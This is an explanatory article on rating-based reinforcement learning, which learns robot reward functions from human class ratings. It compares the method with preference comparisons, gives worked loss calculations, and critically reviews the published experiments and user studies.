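# Rating-based reinforcement learning: learning rewards from absolute human ratings

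## Scores or comparisons: how people's judgments became rewards before 2023

Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) trains a computer-controlled agent, such as a simulated robot, from human judgments of how well it behaves. A person watches one short clip of the agent at a time and puts it in one of a few ordered classes, such as "bad", "ok" or "good". A neural network learns from these ratings to predict a numerical reward, and the agent then learns to behave in ways that earn a high predicted reward. White, Wu and colleagues proposed the method in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), first posted in July 2023. They compared it with preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), in which a person sees two clips and says which one is better.

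In Cheetah, one of the test tasks, a simulated robot should run to the right as fast as possible. Suppose a rater sees a clip, a second or two long, in which the robot has fallen on its back and is kicking the air. Under RbRL, the rater judges the clip by itself and marks it "bad". Under PbRL, the rater compares it with another clip, in which the robot is also on its back but slides a little to the right. The rater picks the sliding robot, but that choice doesn't record that both clips show failures.

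### From labels to a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer writes a reward function, a formula that gives a number for each state the agent can be in and each action it can take there. The agent then searches for a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, that collects the largest total reward over time. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. They learned the reward from people instead, in a loop that White and colleagues later took over with a different label:

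1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The program cuts segments, short stretches of states and actions, out of this behaviour and shows them to a person as clips.
3. The person labels the clips.
4. The program refits the reward model, the network that predicts a reward for each state and action, to all the labels so far.

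The steps run side by side until training ends. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning, the reward model captured just part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons collected throughout training performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons, and their results were more mixed.

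A comparison contains no number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects its outputs to the rater's choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the predicted return of segment A, the sum of the reward model's outputs over the segment. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

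Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$-\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \log P(B \succ A).$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the rater chose A, and the other way round if the rater chose B.

Suppose the reward model gives A a return of 2 and B a return of 1. The formula then gives a 0.73 probability that the rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and the returns move only slightly further apart. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is in the opposite direction and about 2.7 times as strong.

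Adding 10 to both returns makes the chance $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{11})$, which is still 0.73 because the common factor $e^{10}$ cancels. Returns of −8 and −9 also give 0.73. Only the difference between the two returns enters the formula, so the reward model cannot learn from any number of comparisons whether the behaviour it has seen is good or terrible. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute level of the rewards is undetermined, and they normalize the outputs to an average of zero.

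This matters less when every attempt at a task lasts equally long, because a constant bonus per step then helps all policies equally and leaves the best one unchanged. If the agent could end an attempt early, the bonus would reward it simply for continuing. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason, which was that ending an attempt when the robot falls reveals part of the goal.

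Their raters could also choose "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data, or "tie", which set $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ to one half each. A tie pulls the two returns together whatever their level, so two excellent clips get the same label as two very poor ones.

### Earlier work with absolute scores

Absolute feedback is older than this loop. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches the agent live and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has weighed a move's long-term effects before pressing the key.

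Nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris this way. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's table had reached at most five. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. White and colleagues add that always taking the action with the highest predicted feedback may not give an optimal policy in continuous control, where actions such as the forces on a robot's joints can take any value in a range.

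Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that behaviour that earned praise early on earns none later. This could affect any scheme that uses absolute ratings. Comparisons are much less susceptible because the rater judges both clips at the same time.

In the 2010s several groups replaced the key presses with one score for a whole trajectory, the complete record of an attempt. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had an expert rate a robot hand's grasps on a scale from −1000 to +1000. Their model predicted each rating from the forces at the fingertips and estimated the uncertainty of its prediction, and the program requested a rating only when that uncertainty was large. The robot learned to grasp a weighted box in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The last trial needed more ratings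 because a thumb joint failed during it.

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went from the score of a whole trajectory to a reward for each state. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The discounted total over trajectory $i$ is then a weighted sum with the same weights,

$$v_i \approx \theta^\top \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t),$$

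where $v_i$ is the expert's score and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Ordinary least squares finds the weights $\theta$. They tried this on a spoken dialogue system that books appointments, starting from a collection of 1,734 real conversations that users had rated from 1 to 10. A model of those ratings then scored simulated conversations. The learned policy raised predicted satisfaction from 8.27, for a hand-written policy, to 8.45. It did so by shortening conversations from 6.5 turns to 4.8, at some cost in how well the appointments suited both sides.

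Such scores may not need to be fine-grained. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, applied the same kind of regression to finding routes across a satellite image and rounded the scores to a handful of levels. With five levels and 30 random routes to learn from, the resulting policy achieved more than 0.8 of the best possible value on average. This is encouraging for a method built on three or five classes, although the scores came from a program, which does not get tired or change its standards.

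### Why comparisons became the usual label

Christiano and colleagues knew this work but still chose comparisons, mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They chose comparisons especially for continuous control and for tasks without a known reward, such as teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips. They report this as experience from the project and give no figures for it. Daniel and colleagues preferred scores, but they also accepted that humans are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) tries to make scoring more consistent with a better interface. When a person scores a new trajectory, the screen also shows the most relevant earlier ones, and the person can correct old scores.

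Christiano and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure its effect. They replaced the comparisons with each segment's true total reward, supplied by a program, and trained the reward model to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better in continuous control. They think this is probably because the size of the rewards varies greatly in these tasks, which makes the exact numbers hard to fit. In the Atari games, they had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only the sign. The two kinds of label gave clearly different results in these games, but neither was consistently better.

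The ablation is evidence against fitting raw returns in continuous control, but it did not test coarse ratings. It used regression on exact returns, with no human scores, so it cannot show whether people's scores are too inconsistent to use. A rater who chooses between "bad", "ok" and "good" also never supplies a number whose scale could vary widely.

Later theory helps explain the mixed Atari result, at least in a simpler setting. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that numerical rewards are available and ask when it helps to learn from the differences between them instead of from the rewards themselves. In their model, each reward is the sum of a part that depends on the action and a disturbance that depends only on the context, such as the question a chatbot must answer. Subtracting two rewards from the same context cancels the disturbance. But the differences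 can be noisier to learn from, and they prove that for linear reward models neither method is always better. The cancellation applies less neatly to robot clips, because the two segments in a comparison usually start from different states.

### The case against comparisons

White and colleagues make three main complaints about comparisons: a comparison provides a single bit of information, does not show how much better the preferred clip is, and gives the rater no way to report that both clips are bad. They also suspect that PbRL gets stuck more easily on mediocre behaviour, since the algorithm has no measure of how far its behaviour still is from what the user wants.

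Plain comparisons don't record how strongly a person prefers one clip to another, but graded comparisons can. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites work from 2021 in which people answered on a scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", which worked better than strict either-or answers. But a graded answer is still relative, so it doesn't show whether both clips are bad.

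Rating both clips as hopeless lets the agent compare them with other clips, including ones that no rater saw alongside them. In a task of fixed length, the agent does not need the absolute level itself, as the cancelling constant showed. If a rater sorts 100 clips evenly into "bad" and "good", the labels imply an order for 2,500 pairs. El Asri and colleagues made much the same argument for scores in 2016, adding that scoring is less work because nobody has to go through the pairs. The 2,500 orderings are far from independent, however, because they all come from 100 two-way answers, which hold at most 100 bits.

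The single-bit argument also predates RbRL. Daniel and colleagues used it against rankings in 2014, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something that varies in one dimension. That corresponds to telling apart roughly 3 to 15 levels, so a five-class scale looks well within human ability. How much a label really carries depends on how often each answer occurs. If answer $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$, the average information is

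$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits, and rater errors can only reduce it.

| Label | How the answers fall | Bits per label, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50% each way | 1.00 |
| Two-class rating | 50% in each class | 1.00 |
| Two-class rating | 90% and 10% | 0.47 |
| Five-class rating | 20% in each class | 2.32 |
| Five-class rating | 90% in one class, 2.5% in each other | 0.67 |

A five-class rating can thus give more information than two comparisons, or less than one. The second case is realistic because an untrained robot mostly falls over, and an honest rater will call nearly all of its early clips "bad". A comparison is more informative here, because one of two bad clips is usually a little less bad, and it is as likely to be the left one as the right. Comparisons also lose information when raters make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random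 a tenth of the time, which alone lowers the maximum from 1 bit to about 0.71. Both comparisons and ratings are less informative when the reward model can already predict the answer.

White and colleagues list class imbalance, where some rating classes hold far more segments than others, as a limitation of their method. They also note that RbRL may learn a less refined reward because it does not try to separate segments within a class. In their study with non-expert users, the scale had only two classes, so a rating could carry no more than one bit, the same as a comparison. Any advantage for ratings in that study must therefore come from something else, such as how quickly people give them.

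## From ratings to a reward function: the method of 2023

A rater gives one class to a whole clip, but the reward model outputs a number for every step. To connect the two, White and colleagues turn the model's outputs into a probability for each rating class and train the model to give a high probability to the class the rater chose. This requires an extra step compared with learning from comparisons, which needs only the Bradley-Terry formula, because the program also has to work out which returns count as "bad" and which as "good".

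### The loss step by step

Suppose a person has rated six segments and put three in class 0 ("bad"), two in class 1 ("ok") and one in class 2 ("good"). For each segment $\sigma$ the program first computes the predicted return,

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward model's output at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the number of steps, which was 50 in White and colleagues' experiments. Say that the six predicted returns are 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12.

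Min-max normalisation rescales these to the range from 0 to 1:

$$R(\sigma)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma)-\min\hat R}{\max\hat R-\min\hat R}.$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the rated segments. Here the program subtracts 2 from each return and divides by 10, which gives normalised returns of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

The class boundaries $0=B_0\le B_1\le\dots\le B_n=1$ divide the normalised returns into classes, with class $i$ running from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$. In White and colleagues' method, the program sorts the returns and places the inner boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the rater put there. In the example, the three lowest returns go to class 0, so $B_1$ lies halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.4. $B_2$ lies halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.85.

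This step uses only the number of segments in each class, not which segments they were. White and colleagues designed it this way because people differ in how generously they rate. If a stricter rater called five of the six clips "bad", $B_1$ would move from 0.4 to 0.85 without any change in the predictions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead learns the boundaries together with the reward, using graded comparisons. It needs a penalty term because training can otherwise drive the boundaries to arbitrarily large values. RbRL's fixed range prevents this.

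The probability of class $i$ is then

$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}.$$

If $R$ lies between $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent for class $i$ is positive. For all other classes it is zero or negative. The class whose interval contains $R$ gets the highest probability, and the constant $k$ sets how much higher it is. For the segment at 0.5, the three exponents are $-0.05k$, $0.035k$ and $-0.175k$. With $k=30$ the probabilities are 0.072, 0.926 and 0.002. With $k=1$ they are 0.34, 0.37 and 0.30, so "ok" is only slightly more likely than the other classes.

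The last step is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up $-\log Q(c)$ over all rated segments, where $c$ is the class that the rater chose. For $k=30$, and a rater whose classes follow the order of the predicted returns, the numbers are:

| Predicted return | Normalised return | Rating | Q(0) | Q(1) | Q(2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
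| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.926 | 0.002 | 0.077 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.065 |

The total is 0.29. Suppose the rater had instead called the segment with return 5 "ok" and the one with return 7 "bad". Each class still holds the same number of segments, so the boundaries do not move, but the two segments now add about 2.63 each to the total, which rises to 5.39. Training lowers the total by changing the reward model until the segment rated "ok" has the higher return.

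### What the class probabilities look like

The formula for $Q$ is simpler than it seems. Dividing $Q(i+1)$ by $Q(i)$ removes the denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio, the log-odds, is

$$\log\frac{Q(i+1)}{Q(i)}=k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)\,(R-B_{i+1}).$$

This is linear in $R$. It is zero at the boundary between the two classes, where they are equally likely, and steeper when their combined range is wider.

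With only two classes the formula reduces to

$$Q(1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(R-B_1)}},$$

which is ordinary logistic regression. The Bradley-Terry probability has the same shape, with the difference between two clips' returns in place of $k(R-B_1)$. A two-class rating thus works much like a comparison in which the boundary takes the place of the second clip. The rater never sees that second clip, and the program moves it whenever the predictions or the class counts change.

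As $R$ rises, the log-odds move in favour of the higher class at every boundary, so the lowest class is most probable at $R=0$ and the highest at $R=1$. White and colleagues' statement that a class is most probable when the return is at the centre of its stretch is therefore not exact. In their example, with five equally wide classes and $k=30$, "very bad" has a probability of 0.76 at the centre of its stretch and 0.92 at $R=0$. The loss therefore pushes the worst clips to the bottom of the range and the best to the top.

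Kharyal and colleagues repeat the statement about centres and use it to prove that the rater's true reward function need not minimise the RbRL loss. Their conclusion should still hold once the statement is corrected, because if the true returns of the "very good" clips differ, the loss is still lower for a reward model that erases the differences by pushing all of those returns to 1.

### How sharp the classes should be

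White and colleagues describe $k$ as a model of how noisy the labels are. A higher $k$ represents a more reliable rater, but the noise level also depends on the number of classes. With $n$ classes of equal width, a segment at the centre of one class has log-odds of $k/n^2$ for that class over the one next to it. For $k=30$, this is 7.5 with two classes, 1.2 with five and 0.47 with eight. An experiment that varies the number of classes while keeping $k$ fixed therefore also changes the assumed noise level.

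One extreme prediction has a similar effect. If the example gains a seventh segment with a predicted return of 22 and the rating "good", the range doubles. The six old segments then fill the lower half of the scale, and the inner boundaries move to 0.2 and 0.425. For the segment with return 7, the log-odds of "ok" over "bad" drop to a quarter, from 2.55 to 0.64, because both factors in the formula halve. The probability of "ok" falls from 0.93 to 0.65, although neither the segment nor its rating has changed.

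*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) leaves $k$ out of the formula, which amounts to $k=1$. It also normalises within each training batch, so a clip's normalised return can change from one batch to the next.

At $k=1$ the model is never very sure of a rating. With two classes and a boundary at 0.5, even the best segment in the set has only a 0.62 probability of "good". With five equal classes, a segment in the middle of the "bad" stretch has a 0.22 probability of "bad", hardly more than the 0.20 of a random guess. Training can still work, because the corrections may point the right way even when the probabilities are vague. If the boundaries stay fixed, the slope of $\log Q(i)$ is

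$$2k\,(c_i-\bar c),$$

where $c_i$ is the centre of class $i$ and $\bar c$ is the average of all the centres, weighted by their current probabilities. A clip moves up when the centre of its class is above this average and down when it is below.

For $k=1$ and five equal classes, $\bar c$ only ranges from about 0.43 to 0.57. The centre of "good" is 0.7, above this range, so the loss pushes "good" clips all the way to the top, though less strongly than "very good" ones. It likewise pushes both "bad" and "very bad" clips to the bottom, and only "ok" peaks at its centre. At $k=30$, all three inner classes peak within 0.01 of their centres. A low $k$ thus mainly separates above-average clips from below-average ones, while a high $k$ also gives each inner class its own position.

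In January 2025 members of the same group tried a different exponent, $-k(R-c_i)^2$, in which only the squared distance from the class centre counts. The two versions are closely related, since

$$(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})=(R-c_i)^2-\frac{(B_{i+1}-B_i)^2}{4}.$$

The original exponent therefore contains a bonus for wide classes. When all classes have the same width, the bonus cancels and the two versions give identical probabilities. When the widths differ, the most probable class in the new version changes halfway between the centres of neighbouring classes, which is no longer the boundary between them.

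Suppose a rater calls 90 of 100 clips "bad" and 10 "good", and the normalised returns are spread evenly. The boundary is at about 0.9 and the centres are at 0.45 and 0.95. The squared-distance version switches from "bad" to "good" at 0.7, midway between the centres, so it predicts about 30 "good" clips instead of 10. The original version keeps the rater's proportions, which was the purpose of computing the boundaries from the counts.

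The group also varied $k$ and found that values near 1 worked best in many cases, though results varied widely. White and colleagues' illustration used 30, and the group returned to 30 in experiments later that year. The wide variation makes it hard to recommend a value. There is also little reason to expect one value to suit every task, because the sharpness in the formulas depends on the number of classes, their widths and the most extreme predictions.

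### How much of the absolute rating survives

Although the ratings are absolute, the loss does not fix the scale or offset of the learned reward when all segments have the same length. Replacing every output $\hat r$ of the reward model with $a\hat r+b$, where $a$ is positive, multiplies every predicted return by $a$ and adds the same constant to each. Min-max normalisation removes both changes. For instance, predicted returns of −80, −60, −50, −30, −10 and 20 give the same normalised returns as those in the example, and so the same boundaries, probabilities and loss.

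The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when all the returns shift by the same amount, but it depends on their scale, because doubling them makes the predicted choices more certain. The RbRL loss doesn't depend on scale either, so it determines less about the reward than the comparison loss does. A change of scale leaves the best policy the same, as does a shift in tasks of fixed length. If the rated segments differ in length, a constant bonus per step adds more to the long ones, and the RbRL loss changes as well.

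The ratings determine how the segments are spaced relative to each other, but only if the segments fall into more than one class.

Early in training a rater may well call every clip "bad". The formula for $B_1$ then breaks down, because it needs a segment above the last "bad" one. White and colleagues have a rule for empty classes, which gives them zero width. The natural way to apply it here is to put all the inner boundaries at 1, so that "bad" covers the whole range. The probability of "bad" is then

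$$Q(0)=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-k(1-R)}}.$$

The loss now pushes normalised returns towards 0, but normalisation always puts the highest one at exactly 1. At that point $Q(0)$ is only $1/n$, so with three classes the top segment has a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, whatever the reward model does. The labels don't determine which segment should be on top, so the loss is just as low with the worst segment there as with the best. If the reward model gave all the segments the same return, which would be a reasonable reading of the ratings, the normalisation would divide zero by zero.

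So the loss cannot represent "all of these are bad", a judgment that comparisons could not express either. The person can give that judgment, but it affects the reward only once some clip gets a different rating. A mixed set can have the same problem if the program trains on small batches. Luu and colleagues found that batches from a single class disrupted the choice of boundaries, and that the reward model then tended to predict the dominant class for everything, so they sampled from every class for each batch.

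### Adding a regression term

In RbRL, cross-entropy already penalises distant errors much more than near ones. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that it treats the classes as unrelated, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. Their objection holds for an ordinary classifier, which produces a separate score for each class. RbRL instead computes all the class probabilities from a single number on an ordered scale, and by the log-odds formula they fall steadily on either side of the class that contains it. In the worked example with $k=30$, the loss for the segment at the top of the range is 0.07 if the rater calls it "good", 2.8 if the rating is "ok" and 18.1 if it is "bad".

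The objection is stronger if it concerns the size of the gaps. The loss never uses the rating numbers as quantities, so nothing makes the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 2 to 3. Wu and colleagues turn each rating $y$ into a target return,

$$R_{\text{target}}=\log\Big(1+\alpha\sum_t y\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the steps of the segment and $\alpha$ is 0.5. They chose the logarithm to keep large values in check and training stable. It doesn't make the steps equal, however. For a segment of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33, so the first step is nearly five times as large as the second.

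The regression loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the squared difference between this target and the predicted return before normalisation. The full loss combines it with the RbRL cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2}+\log\lambda_{\text{cls}}+\frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}^2}+\log\lambda_{\text{reg}}.$$

Training adjusts the two $\lambda$ values along with the reward model. A smaller $\lambda$ gives its loss more weight, and the logarithms penalize large $\lambda$ values, which would otherwise shrink both weighted losses toward zero. For a given cross-entropy, the best $\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2$ equals $L_{\text{CE}}$, and the same holds for the regression term. With both at their best values, $L$ is half the sum of $\log L_{\text{CE}}$ and $\log L_{\text{reg}}$, plus a constant. Halving either loss therefore lowers $L$ by the same amount, whatever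 units the loss is in.

The regression term also restores an absolute level, though Wu and colleagues don't give this as a reason for including it. Shifting or stretching the predicted returns now changes the loss, and a clip in the lowest class has a target of exactly 0. If the rater calls every clip "bad", the reward model can meet all the targets by predicting 0 throughout, although normalisation is still a problem for the cross-entropy term.

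Wu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running on four legs. A synthetic rater, a program that labels segments using the task's true reward, supplied 2,000 ratings early in training. The experiments used two to six rating classes and $k=30$ throughout. Over 10 runs per setting, the combined loss consistently did better than the original RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also did better than an agent trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm, PPO. That second comparison favors the new method because it uses the best of five class counts, chosen after seeing the results.

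The improvement over RbRL is hard to explain because the new term changes both the spacing of the classes and the absolute level. Wu and colleagues also tested each term alone and the two together with equal fixed weights. The cross-entropy-only version is a useful control because its single learned weight rescales the RbRL loss without moving its minimum. Regression alone did well in some cases but was less reliable across tasks and numbers of classes. Equal weights generally did better than either term alone, and learned weights did better still, except in a few settings in the pole-balancing and walking tasks where the differences were small.

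## What the first experiments showed, and later tests of the number of classes

White and colleagues tested their method with three kinds of rater: a program, one of the authors, and 20 people who had never seen the tasks. They varied the number of rating classes for the program and the author. The 20 non-experts chose between only two classes, so their results cannot show whether ordinary users would do better with more classes.

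### Synthetic raters on Walker and Quadruped

The program gave 1,000 labels on the two-legged Walker and 2,000 on the four-legged Quadruped, both simulated robots. When it compared two segments, it always preferred the one with the higher true return. For ratings, White and colleagues divided the full range of possible segment returns into equal intervals, one for each class. They ran each configuration 10 times, for 4 million steps per run, and gave both methods the same networks and settings, which they took from a 2021 benchmark for PbRL.

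The experiments also used the benchmark's method for choosing what to label. The program trains several reward models at once and requests a label where their predictions differ most. For RbRL, it picks the segment whose predicted rewards have the largest standard deviation across the models.

On Walker, RbRL performed better as the number of classes grew, and it beat PbRL with five or six classes. On Quadruped, its performance fell as the number grew, and it beat PbRL with two or three.

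Evenly spaced thresholds could explain the Walker result. Suppose a segment can earn at most 60 points and a robot just learning to stand earns between 5 and 25. With two classes, the threshold is at 30, so every segment gets the lower rating and the reward model learns nothing from them. With six classes, the thresholds are 10 points apart, and the same segments fall into three classes. More classes should then help on Quadruped too, but they made performance worse there. White and colleagues suspect that evenly spaced thresholds were a poor fit for Quadruped, but they didn't try others. The loss may also be a cause, because with a fixed $k$ the predicted classes become less distinct as their number rises.

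The two methods received equal numbers of labels, but Kharyal and colleagues point out that a person must assess twice as many clips to give the same number of comparisons as ratings. At the speeds White and colleagues later measured with real people, 1,000 ratings would take about 71 minutes and 1,000 comparisons about 115. The synthetic tests therefore favored PbRL by not counting this extra effort. They were also easy for both methods, because the program supplying the labels never made a mistake or changed its standards.

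### An author rates Cheetah with two to eight classes

In the next test, one of the paper's authors rated clips of the Cheetah robot on each scale from two to eight classes, completing three training runs per scale. RbRL did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight.

White and colleagues conclude that more classes usually help, until the rater can no longer attach a clear meaning to each one. This is plausible, because most people can say what separates "bad" from "very bad" but would struggle to describe the difference between the fifth and sixth of eight levels. But the evidence is thin. With only three runs per scale, chance could easily have affected the results, and all 21 runs depend on one rater, an author who knew the method well and knew which scale was in use. The classes were also less distinct in the loss, which could have contributed to the drop at eight classes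 even if the ratings were perfect.

### The study with 20 non-experts

Seven participants trained Cheetah, seven trained Swimmer, and six trained Hopper, a one-legged robot. For Cheetah and Swimmer, the goal matched the reward function that comes with the task, so White and colleagues could use that function to score the results. For Hopper, they asked for a backflip, which had no available reward function.

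Each participant used both methods on the same robot, in random order. They watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour, and could ask for a practice round. They then spent 30 minutes labelling clips of one to two seconds, filled in a questionnaire, rested for 10 minutes and did the same with the other method. At the end, they compared the two methods in a final questionnaire. The agent and the reward model learned while the participant was labelling, and training continued without the participant until it reached 4 million steps.

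The strengths of this design are that both methods got the same amount of human time, which is what a user has to give, and that each person served as their own control. But nobody corrected the agent after the first half hour, so both methods risked missing part of the task, as Christiano and colleagues had seen with early labels.

On Cheetah and Swimmer, the average return with RbRL rose quickly early in training and was similar to or better than the average with PbRL. One Cheetah run with ratings ended with a return below −10. All the other runs, with either method, ended above zero and usually above 20. In a group of seven runs, one that ends at −10 pulls the average down to about 16 if the other six end at 20.

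White and colleagues suggest that some participants did poorly on Cheetah because they didn't understand the task. This explanation doesn't fit the failed run very well, since the same person also trained Cheetah with comparisons and that run ended above zero. Misunderstanding could still be the reason if the person rated first and understood the task only in the second session. Another possible reason is that ratings are easier to get badly wrong than comparisons, for instance if someone calls nearly every clip "bad".

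White and colleagues added a separate plot of only the three best users on each robot, to exclude the poor performers. In this plot, RbRL is consistently ahead of PbRL and learns faster. The plot is weak evidence because it selects people by their results. If results follow a normal distribution, the best three of seven average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If White and colleagues picked the three separately for each method, the selection would favour the method with more variable results, even if the two were equally good on average. The median of all seven would have limited the influence of the failed run without discarding anyone.

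An author also trained Cheetah and Swimmer with both methods. RbRL did better on both robots, and the author's runs beat the non-experts' average with either method. But the author did only one run for each combination of robot and method, and knew which method the paper was proposing.

For the backflip, White and colleagues made videos of the learned policies and compared the best policy from each method. Both robots could do a backflip, and the robot trained with ratings came closer to the researchers' own idea of a good backflip. They don't report how many of the 12 policies learned to flip, and they didn't ask outsiders to judge the videos without knowing which method produced them.

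The paper gives means and standard errors for these experiments but no significance test. Because every participant used both methods, a simple option would have been a sign test, which counts how many people did better with each. With seven people, all seven would have to do better with the same method to reach the usual 5% level ($p = 0.016$), since six out of seven gives $p = 0.125$. A group this small can reveal a large, consistent advantage but can easily miss a moderate one.

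### How quickly people rate and compare

Participants averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. Rating was faster on all three robots, and the gap was widest on Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attributed this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

These figures count labels, but each comparison involves two clips. At 8.7 comparisons per minute, people watched 17.4 clips per minute, so overall they watched more clips when comparing than when rating. In Cheetah they watched fewer, because each comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. The speed advantage of ratings therefore depends on how much the reward model can learn from each label.

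Over 30 minutes, the averages come to about 421 ratings or 261 comparisons. Each label carries at most one bit, so the ratings could carry more information in total. But if fewer than about 15% of the clips fall into the rarer class, the ratings carry less information than evenly split comparisons. This could easily happen early in training.

A finer scale could add information, but it might also slow people down. White and colleagues measured speed only with two classes, which is about the simplest rating a person can give, so their figure of 14 ratings per minute may not apply to a five-class scale.

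### What the participants thought

After each session, participants answered questions about how demanding the work was, how successful they had been, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, discouraged or annoyed they felt. They found comparisons more demanding and difficult than ratings, and felt more insecure and discouraged when giving them. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings.

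But when White and colleagues asked participants which method they liked more, the answers were evenly split. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. White and colleagues conclude that liking is very subjective and that this question is less informative than the others. The answers on frustration and success are also subjective, however, so it is hard to justify discounting only the question on which ratings did not come out ahead. A more natural reading is that people found ratings easier but did not enjoy them more.

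Like the speed figures, the questionnaire covers only ratings with two classes. People seem to prefer more than two when they can choose freely. The eight participants in a 2026 study by Kharyal and colleagues used between 4 and 12.

### Limits that White and colleagues name

White and colleagues expect ratings to become less consistent as people tire or lose attention, but leave measuring this to future work. They could have measured it in their own study. Someone who rates 400 clips in half an hour could see a few of them twice, early and late in the session, and the share of ratings that changed would show how much the person's standards had shifted.

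The paper also warns that long training can worsen class imbalance, because the clips come from the agent's current behaviour and may all be of similar quality.

Ratings don't distinguish between clips in the same class, which matters most when there are only two classes and the goal is open-ended. On Cheetah, once a rater accepts a steady run as "good", a faster one gets the same label. White and colleagues suggest first using ratings to teach the agent the basics of the task, then using comparisons between similar clips to refine what it learned, but they didn't test this.

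### The number of classes in later experiments

The opposite results on Walker and Quadruped turned up again in later work from the same group. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, which they first posted in January 2025 as *RbRL2.0*, ran the original RbRL on six tasks with three to six classes. These are the average returns over 10 runs, with standard errors:

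| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 342 ± 48 | 403 ± 61 | 350 ± 40 | 307 ± 40 |
| Ball-in-cup | 706 ± 104 | 789 ± 85 | 698 ± 105 | 829 ± 58 |
| Finger-spin | 531 ± 31 | 512 ± 24 | 558 ± 45 | 560 ± 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 163 ± 42 | 239 ± 35 | 205 ± 16 | 235 ± 46 |
| Walker | 633 ± 49 | 606 ± 44 | 723 ± 41 | 798 ± 29 |
| Quadruped | 454 ± 89 | 308 ± 62 | 228 ± 40 | 200 ± 46 |

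The return on Walker is 165 points higher with six classes than with three, about 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. On Quadruped it is 255 points lower, or about 2.5 standard errors. In the other four tasks, the gap between the best and worst number of classes is at most about 1.5 standard errors. Chance could account for that, so the table gives no good reason to choose one number of classes over another for those tasks.

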